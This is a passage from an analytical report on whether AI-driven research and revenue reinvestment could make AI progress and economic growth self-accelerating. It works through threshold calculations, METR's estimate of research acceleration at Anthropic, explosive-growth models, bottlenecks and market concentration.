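| Research loop | (discoveries to capability × capability to algorithms) ÷ (1 − effect of earlier discoveries) | 0.3 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Revenue buys training compute and data | revenue to capability × (capability to training compute + capability to data) | 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.3 |
| Revenue buys research compute | revenue to capability × capability to algorithms × (discoveries to experimental compute + discoveries to inference compute) ÷ (1 − effect of earlier discoveries) | 0.3 × 1 × (0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.24 |

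The total is 1.14, so progress accelerates, although the research loop alone would reach only 0.6 and fade. If better models raised revenue half as strongly, with an elasticity of 0.15 instead of 0.3, the total would be 0.87 and the whole system would fade, because both parts that involve money depend on how much revenue rises when models improve.

Cunningham and colleagues say that "revenue" in this condition can mean a country's whole output, one AI company's sales, or a company's budget. If it means a budget, the elasticity includes the extra money that investors supply when a model improves. For a company that spends its revenue only on training compute, the part about training compute and data corresponds to the returns exponent in the one-company model.

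For a single company, the condition assumes that additions to compute grow in proportion to revenue, which means the reinvested share stays constant. It also assumes that the company can buy more chips without driving up their price. The second assumption was already doubtful for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, when it rented extra compute on expensive short contracts.

### The 15 percent threshold

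Cunningham and colleagues put real numbers only into the version without the money loop. Including money would require five more elasticities. They rearrange what is left into three factors, whose product has to be above 1:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and compute. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1.
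2. The response of research effort to better models is the factor that nobody has measured well.
3. The response of capability to better algorithms comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of AI models into one number. They estimate this factor at about 6.5.

The response of research effort therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A point is a small step, such as the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

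To see how close Anthropic was, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. Anthropic would have needed a more than ninefold gain to reach the required 15 percent.

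The 9 percent is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one straightforward reading of the survey result, AI help would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in one hour. Redwood, an AI safety group, considers that very unlikely. Surveys like this also have a poor record. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), where Cunningham works, judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

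But the 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is one of several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and the highest is a tenfold gain each year from all software improvements. Using that estimate, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which 9 percent would exceed. Other evidence could point to a higher threshold. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, and if research effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change them by close to a factor of ten.

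The calibration also describes an average over roughly the past year and a half, and the gain from each additional point has probably risen. Forethought estimated in 2025 that once AI has fully taken over the work of improving AI, there is about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone would keep accelerating. Unlike Cunningham and colleagues' figure, this estimate leaves out human labour as a limit, so both can be right.

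### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. It studied internal data on models, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

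That estimate has a wide margin of error. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less to such tests.

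Part of the result depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace could also explain the data from public models alone. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, ruled out that explanation.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster.

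Anthropic's statements have been more cautious than its data. In August it told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it said it had plausibly exceeded this factor, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

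Anthropic's staff and compute were also growing, so a doubled pace does not prove self-sustaining acceleration. A loop with a strength below 1 can also double the pace for a while before the pace falls back as new ideas become harder to find. The test is whether the pace keeps rising when staff and compute do not grow.

METR's finding does imply a very large effect on individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works at METR but had no part in the project, and she reconstructs the effect in four steps:

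1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If overall progress doubled because of better algorithms alone, the algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
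3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months she puts it at around 10 times.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which fits.

The squaring in the second step assumes that Anthropic did not also speed up its purchases of research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would have had a strong reason to, because researchers with more ideas need more chips to test them. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both double, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up and compute for 45 percent. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, rather than METR's 80 percent.

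If he is right, the reinvestment loop caused much of the speed-up, since revenue and investors paid for the additional chips. But Anthropic was already buying more compute every year before the speed-up, so only purchases beyond that trend can explain why progress got faster.

By Tadepalli's formula, a fourfold gain in labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.1, or about 5 percent for each of the 16 points. The twelvefold gain that Cotra mentions speeds it up by a factor of 3.9, or at most 9 percent per point if the internal models score at least as high as Opus 4.8. Both averages are below the 15 percent threshold.

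The latest gains may be above the threshold. Going from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.8. At 15 percent per point, that equals a little over four points on the index. If Anthropic's models improved by less than that between the two reports, the recent gain per point was above the threshold. This inference depends on two self-reported figures from employees.

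The main figure in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, indicating that much depends on what the word means. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The percentage measures who does the work, so a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without getting results any sooner.

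Faster research has not yet produced faster revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2026, a period in which METR found models improving at twice their old pace. Price cuts and stronger rivals explain some of this, and customers may need time to find uses for better models. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and progress on these may be too narrow to add much revenue, even if it improves algorithms. In that case the research loop would be strong, but the parts of the condition that involve money would stay weak.

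### What could hold research back

An elasticity can fall as soon as one necessary input runs short. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this judgement, so outsiders have to rely on more general evidence.

Compute for experiments is the most disputed bottleneck. In Tadepalli's formula, labour can partly replace compute, so ten times as much labour with the same chips speeds up progress 3.5-fold. If every idea instead needs a fixed amount of chip time, the extra labour doesn't speed up progress, because the new ideas have to wait for chips. Economists have tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by studying how companies respond when chip prices change relative to salaries, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

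Training compute can also limit research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic improvements have brought gains of about 2.5-fold a year at large scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Some ideas may therefore help only in a training run bigger than any the company can afford today. If so, the research loop can't get far ahead of the reinvestment loop.

More revenue does not always buy more chips. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world's total has grown because they still use a limited share of that total. Once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend on how fast the world produces chips. If several companies with rising revenue then bid for the same supply, much of their money will go into higher prices. In the one-company model, this would lower the returns exponent even if the researchers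 were just as productive.

Chips also need electricity. Jafari and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit on the rate of improvement from a site's power supply, cooling and data connections. They prove that growth can't become explosive when such a limit holds, whatever the exponent would otherwise be. Local opposition can lower this limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

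Human judgement may be a weaker limit than it was a year ago. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but do poorly on complex debugging. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But if AI can do nine-tenths of a research project and a person has to do the rest, the person's share still limits how fast the project can go.

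The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can speed up only one. Even if that step then needed no compute, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a time and then stalls until AI can speed up the other step. Some algorithms also have a limited room for improvement, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They add that much progress may come from better training data, which AI companies might not be able to obtain at the same pace.

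### What nobody has measured

Cunningham and colleagues' formula depends on the share of research spending that goes to running models, and almost no figures exist for that share. Estimates of the compute used to train models released since 2024 are uncertain, so nobody outside the companies knows how fast algorithms have improved since then. METR also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

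The most important missing number for the money loop is how much a company's revenue or funding rises when its models improve. Companies get a rough idea of this with each model release, but so many other things change at the same time that even they may not be able to isolate the effect. Cunningham and colleagues have left the full condition, with money included, for future work.

The best evidence on the research side would come from an experiment in which an AI company gives randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute than others. This is expensive. Using AI agents in place of the additional staff would be cheaper, and a survey of research managers would be cheaper still. The survey would ask how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If doubling only the researchers would barely help, compute for experiments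 is the bottleneck.

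## Extending the calculation to the whole economy

A single company can buy chips from other firms and win customers from its rivals, but the world as a whole has to make every chip it uses and has no outside customers. The one-company model therefore doesn't carry over, and economists instead calculate how an economy's output responds to its own growth. Output, the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, replaces revenue. The savings rate, the fraction of output that goes into machines, buildings and research instead of consumption, replaces the reinvested share.

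### Machines and people

Suppose a workshop has ten machinists and ten lathes, and the owner spends the profits on ten more lathes. Output rises a little, because a broken lathe no longer stops anyone's work, but ten people can't run twenty lathes. Every economy meets this limit when it saves, because it can turn output into more machines but not into more people. Children take about two decades to grow up, and parents in rich countries have not had more of them as incomes rose.

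If AI and robots can do the machinists' work, the owner can buy both the lathes and the labour to run them. Doubling both doubles output, and the larger profits pay for another doubling. Output then grows at a steady rate, possibly a very fast one. Growth speeds up if the machines also do research. Finding a better lathe design takes the same work whether one workshop uses it or a thousand do, so an economy with twice as many machines can make twice as many goods and also find more designs that improve all its machines.

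Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of advanced AI, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

AI labour can grow much faster than a population. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The base is still small, though. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones, compared with more than three billion human workers.

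### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how much automation would make growth explosive, so that the equations reach infinity in finite time. Their condition is:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy: making goods and services (fY), software research (fS), chip research (fH) and all other research (fA). Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in a field. If research effort rises by 1 percent and stays higher, the field's technology ends up 1/β percent better than it would have been, so the gain is larger where β is low. The term 1 − α is labour's share of income, the part that goes to wages.

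The easiest way to follow the reasoning is to trace the effects of an extra 1 percent of AI labour around the economy. AI labour here means all the work that the world's AI systems can do, which depends on the number and quality of chips and the efficiency of the software.

1. In production, the extra AI labour eventually raises output by fY percent. A constant share of output goes on chips, so the number of chips also rises by fY percent.
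2. In software research, effort rises by fS percent and software improves by fS/βS percent. Every existing chip then does that much more work.
3. In chip research, the same steps make chips fH/βH percent better.
4. In other research, new ideas raise output by fA/βA percent. Higher output pays for more ordinary machines, which raise output again, and dividing by 1 − α adds this second effect. The extra output then buys more chips.

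The sum is the further percentage increase in AI labour that results from an initial 1 percent increase. If it is above 1, each round adds more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues add up loop strengths for a single company in much the same way.

With βS = 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, the terms have these values when AI does all the work in one field:

| Field | Term at full automation |
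|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 |
| Software research | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Chip research | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |
| All other research | 1 ÷ (0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 |

The total is 7.54, so automating a little over 13 percent of tasks in every field (1 ÷ 7.54) is enough to cross the line. Automating 20 percent of chip research and nothing else reaches the line, and automating any more crosses it. Automating software research alone reaches the line only when AI does all of it.

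Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the total because chips have improved enormously relative to the research effort put into them. If chip research stopped producing improvements, the three remaining terms would add up to 2.54, and AI would have to do 39 percent of tasks in every other field.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. If that were the automated share of all software research, and AI did 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else, the current total would be 0.59. The true figure is probably lower, because work an AI leads under human supervision is only partly automated and Anthropic is far ahead of most of the world's software researchers.

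### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other fields. They calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress, and the equations reach infinity within six years.

The total in this case is 1.33, made up of 1 from software research, 0.25 from chip research, 0.05 from production and 0.03 from other research. Most of the margin above 1 therefore comes from a small amount of automated chip research. Without it the total would be 1.08, only slightly above 1, and growth would take much longer to explode.

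The result also depends heavily on full automation of software research. In the condition, better software can replace chips in research as well as anywhere else. But Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic gives experimental compute a weight of 0.45 in software progress, and better software doesn't add chips for experiments. With his weights, the total falls from 1.33 to about 1.02, which is still above the line, but by far less than the uncertainty in any of the β values.

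### Why the savings rate drops out

The savings rate does not appear in the condition. Suppose one economy puts 20 percent of its output into machines and another 10 percent. If output rises by 1 percent in both, spending on machines also rises by 1 percent in both. The savings rate affects how many machines an economy has, but not how strongly one round of growth leads to the next. The share of output spent on research is absent for the same reason.

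A measure that only lowers reinvestment, such as a requirement to pay out more profit to shareholders, would therefore delay explosive growth without preventing it. In the one-company model, a deep enough cut in reinvestment sent even a company with a returns exponent above 1 into permanent decline. This does not happen in the whole-economy model while people still do some of the work in production. After a cut, the stock of machines shrinks to what the smaller savings can maintain, but software, chip designs and other ideas do not wear out. Research keeps adding to them, and growth eventually picks up again.

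The delay could still be long, and a cut in spending would have a larger effect than the condition suggests. Davidson and colleagues treat the automated shares as given, but AI companies raise those shares by spending on compute. If they spend less, AI takes over tasks later and the economy reaches the line later.

A measure would keep the economy below the line only if it changed part of the condition. A rule that kept AI out of chip research would raise the share of tasks elsewhere that AI had to do for the economy to cross the line from 13 to 39 percent. A reinvested share that kept falling as the economy grew would also keep the economy below the line, because spending on chips would then rise by less than 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in output.

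### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduces a computer model in which investment determines how much work AI can do. The model runs through three linked parts:

1. Investment buys chips, and research makes chips and software more efficient. Together these give "effective compute".
2. Larger training runs allow AI to do more kinds of task, and the compute left over for inference determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
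3. Digital workers, people, ordinary machines and natural resources produce output. Part of the output pays for more compute, and the cycle starts again.

A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker for the whole world, sets investment to maximize people's lifetime consumption, giving less weight to later years. The planner can sharply raise investment as soon as it expects large returns, which a constant savings rate would not allow.

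In the model Epoch AI released in March 2025, investment in compute exceeds 10 percent of world output well before AI produces much. That is about 50 times the level when the model was released. While tasks are being automated, the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3 percent a year. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world builds enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

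Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that simulated growth passed 20 percent a year when AI could do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passed 30 percent a year, the rate they call explosive, when AI could do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. (Davidson and colleagues use "explosive" for growth that accelerates without limit.) Potlogea and Ho thought these results too aggressive. The default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

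They tried to slow growth in the model by adding three assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors do not know how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, and people who lose their tasks to AI never move to other tasks. With all three included, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

The default run also has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025. This is optimal for the model's planner because the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, and full automation would let AI capture much of that value. Adding investor uncertainty and uncaptured research value to the model lowered the initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still many times what companies spend. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap. They see it as some evidence that the world invests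 too little in AI, but acknowledge that investors may know something the model leaves out.

The second explanation seems likelier, since the same run produces a growth rate that they reject. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI has since called the $25 trillion result dubious because uncertainty about returns holds real investors back. Epoch AI's guide to the model warns that the model's numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns it shows, and that some odd results come from errors in the software's search for the best investment path.

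The technical paper *GATE* (2025) lists several omissions from its model. The model has no technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow. It also has no limit on training data, no competition between AI companies, and no distinction between office work and physical work that would need robots. These omissions probably make growth too fast.

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it. He valued its treatment of chips and software, because better software improves every chip already in use while a better chip design improves only new ones. His only real disagreement was with the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. He thought it accumulates algorithms and hardware, which people can use to start or stop digital workers as needed. He also saw a significant limitation in the model's use of a single fixed number to describe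 how human and AI work depend on each other. AI that does routine jobs for an expert today might later supervise or replace the expert, and he thought this could change the model's main conclusions.

Golub also pointed out that a planner is a poor guide to policy. Real companies ignore both the benefits their research brings to others and the dangers it creates, so they may invest too little or too much. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies to see how far they shift the results, which he called the easiest next step.

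### Tasks that stay scarce

Under Davidson and colleagues' condition, an extra 1 percent of AI labour raises output by a fixed percentage, however much AI labour the economy already has. Many economists doubt this. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses, and once it has enough diagnoses, extra ones don't help it treat more patients.

The economist Charles Jones calls the scarce tasks weak links. In one of his examples, cited in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

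Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the most that automation can add while some tasks stay scarce. Suppose machines do one group of tasks in unlimited quantities, and nothing else changes:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s)), raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ)

Here s is the share of total spending that went to those tasks beforehand. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another at all, and when σ is 1, the formula gives infinite output.

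| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work, a third of output | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. GATE's default setting corresponds to about 0.61, so its bottlenecks are much weaker, which explains part of the difference in results. GATE projects growth of 20 percent a year at 30 percent automation. If automation stopped there, even unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would, at that setting, raise the economy's total labour input by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5, depending on whether people moved to the remaining tasks. That increase equals three to five years of 20 percent growth, so growth can continue at that rate only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

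Jones and Tonetti find the same thing in historical data. They estimate that productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with existing machines still improving.

They then simulate two futures. If AI automates tasks at the historical pace of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060. Growth can become infinite only if every essential task can be automated. If 5 percent of tasks are never automated, unlimited automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those remaining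 tasks.

Jones and Tonetti do not reject explosive growth. They describe an earlier paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which stresses bottlenecks but allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research. Davidson and colleagues respond to the bottleneck objection, finding that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

The speed remains in dispute. In Jones and Tonetti's two cases, machines initially take over 1.7 percent and 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. By their approximate formula, growth becomes explosive above about 1.75 percent, so American business has been almost exactly at the threshold. Their measurements are too rough to tell which side it is on. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and halving its estimates removes nearly all of the advantage over people that machines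 have in their results.

### Research that machines cannot share out

Even if every research task is automated, doubling the number of AI researchers may not double the rate at which they find ideas. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models overlook this. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make and test some improvements before they can start on others.

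Trammell proposes that effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing work among them and combining the results. If that technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual calculation holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, explosive growth comes later. If it improves even more slowly, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

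This matters most for software research. Its β comes from a period when companies added human researchers at a moderate pace, and a sudden thousandfold increase could be far outside that range. But AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when they replace people. Nobody has measured the ceiling. To find it, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, for a fixed time, and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

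### Chips, power and construction

The savings rate drops out of the condition only if money can always buy more chips. If factories could make only a fixed number each year, whatever the price, extra output would buy no extra AI labour, and the terms for production and other research would disappear. The terms for software research and chip research would remain. Together they make up 6 of the original 7.54, so the cap would change little as long as factories could switch to each new design on time.

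In practice, a new generation of chips often needs new equipment or a new factory, and new data centres need power connections. If these take years, the effect of chip research is delayed by years too. Until then, software research has to sustain the acceleration alone, and at full automation it only just reaches 1. Epoch AI expects lengthening construction times to slow the growth of compute. According to its article on lead times, AI companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by diverting chips from other uses, but that would leave less compute for experiments.

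GATE includes part of this problem, because building compute faster costs disproportionately more in the model. Its technical paper says the model does not fully capture shortages of electricity or chip-making capacity, and that including them could substantially change when automation happens and how far it goes.

Land and raw materials can also hold growth back, because the planet has a limited supply of them. If they earned a tenth of all income, taken from the share of machines and buildings, the value for fully automated production would fall from 1 to 0.86. Machines that only built more machines would then bring slower and slower growth. Research could make up the difference, and the chip research term is many times larger than it would need to be.

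Construction delays are a weaker objection than scarce tasks, because a growing economy can build more factories and power stations. Forethought gives the software loop about an even chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip design loop about 65 percent, and the chip production loop about 80 percent. The production loop is the most likely to keep accelerating but the slowest to start. Limits on energy or waste heat would eventually stop all three.

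### The effect on output so far

AI has added little to measured growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, estimated that building AI infrastructure contributed 0.14 percentage points to American growth in late 2025, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The spending itself would have contributed 0.75 points, but much of the equipment was imported, and national accounts subtract imports because they were produced abroad.

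The official figure is probably too low. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made abroad and sells many of them there, so the statistics miss most of the income from the design work. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that this omission lowers measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

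Both numbers cover making and installing equipment. The loop also depends on AI raising output when people use it, and the evidence for that is thin. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour of work was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates that AI will add from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

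Weak growth in 2026 is not strong evidence against an eventual explosion, because an accelerating loop starts small. When Jones and Tonetti simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, a future with explosive growth and one in which growth fades are indistinguishable for 75 years. The productivity figures are much harder to reconcile with GATE's default run, in which the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. They are also hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case, in which growth is already 4.2 percent a year when the simulation starts in 2020.

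## Testing whether reinvestment concentrates the market

Models of the whole economy treat the AI industry as a single block, so they can't show whether one company ends up with most of it. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the reinvestment loop pushes the market toward concentration by giving a cumulative advantage to companies that can already afford a lot of compute. The article reviews other research and does not measure the effect.

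Every AI company has a reinvestment loop, including the small ones. Reinvestment concentrates the market only if the loop runs faster at larger companies because of their size.

### Two companies in the one-company model

Suppose two companies follow the one-company model, with the same constant k and the same reinvested share. One starts with revenue of 200 and the other with 100. Since k and the share are the same for both, they cancel out when the companies are compared:

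next year's revenue ratio = this year's revenue ratio, raised to the power of the returns exponent

| Returns exponent | Ratio at start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Larger company's share of combined revenue, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.74 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 59% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 1.2 | 2 | 2.30 | 2.71 | 3.31 | 77% |

With an exponent of 1 and a reinvested share of 70 percent, both companies grow by 40 percent a year. Each nearly triples its revenue in three years, and the larger one still has two-thirds of the total, so fast growth alone does not concentrate a market. With an exponent of 0.8, both companies also grow, but the smaller one grows faster and catches up. The larger company's share rises only when the exponent is above 1, and by year 10 it is then 73 times as large as the other.

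The ratio doesn't depend on what share the two companies reinvest, but that share can determine whether the smaller company survives. If both reinvest 50 percent and the exponent is 1.2, the smaller company declines, as in the earlier example, while the larger one grows from 200 to 259 in three years.

This example assumes that the smaller company learns nothing from the larger one's research and that neither loses sales when the other cuts its prices. Even modest copying changes the result. Suppose copying makes the smaller company's spending as effective as if it had closed a quarter of the gap to the larger one's, so that its first 70 has the effect of 87.5. With an exponent of 1.2, the ratio then falls from 2 to 1.48 in three years instead of rising to 3.31.

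Investors can also offset the larger company's advantage. The smaller company has to spend 140 percent of its revenue to match its rival's spending of 140, and it can do so for as long as investors supply the other 70.

### Why size might help

The best reason to expect an exponent above 1 is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion (an invented figure), a company with 100 million customers spends $100 per customer, and a company with 50 million spends $200. Epoch AI notes that companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while running a copy takes only a few dozen.

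Extra compute lets a company run more copies of a model and train better ones. Epoch AI combines the two effects in a formula where output equals inference compute multiplied by training compute raised to a power c. It derives c from how much inference compute a company can save by training a model for longer, and puts it at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a company that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output. The formula holds only within limits, because training can replace inference over only a few powers of ten, and more training eventually stops improving the model at a given task.

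Revenue can also grow more slowly than output. If doubling compute quadruples output, but customers will buy that much only at half the price, revenue doubles and the returns exponent is exactly 1.

Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and Market Dominance*, study when a leader extends its lead, a pattern called increasing dominance. Suppose an improvement is worth an extra $1 per customer. It earns $100 million for a company with 100 million customers and $50 million for one with half as many, so the larger company has more reason to pay for it. The improvement then wins customers from the smaller company, whose next improvement is worth even less. But they also find that this pattern can fail if investment is less effective for leaders than for laggards, or if companies look far ahead. Copying creates the first condition, because a laggard spends less than the leader did to get the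 same improvement.

Gilbert and Newbery (1982) explain in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* why an established company may outbid a newcomer for a patent. In an invented example, a company earns 100 as the only seller of a product. If a newcomer gets the patent on a substitute, competition lowers prices, so the established company earns 40 and the newcomer earns 30. The newcomer would therefore pay up to 30 for the patent, while the established company would pay up to 60 to keep its monopoly. The established company would pay more whenever one seller earns more than two competing sellers earn together.

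In AI, the prize could be a long contract for scarce chips. But a chip contract does not exclude rivals the way a patent does, so the leader would have to keep outbidding them for every new supply. AI also has several established companies, each of which would prefer that another paid to keep newcomers out. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) identifies a further limit. When nobody knows who will invent something first, and the invention would replace the old product, the established company invests less than the newcomer because much of its gain would replace its own sales.

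Cash can also help a company drive out rivals that depend on outside investors. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) models investors who can't tell whether a company's poor results come from bad luck or bad management, so they threaten to stop funding it if it does badly. This gives a rich rival a reason to make the company do badly, for example by cutting prices until its investors leave. Investors can defend the company by promising to fund it through bad years, but then its managers have less to fear from wasting money.

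OpenAI is more exposed to this than Anthropic, since investors cover about half of its costs. But the price cutting has partly gone the other way. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for business customers who had used up what they bought, which let OpenAI win business by being more flexible. So OpenAI, which needs investors, was undercutting Anthropic, which mostly covers its own costs. Anthropic gave discounts too, but it was not acting like a rich company using low prices to drive out a poorer one.

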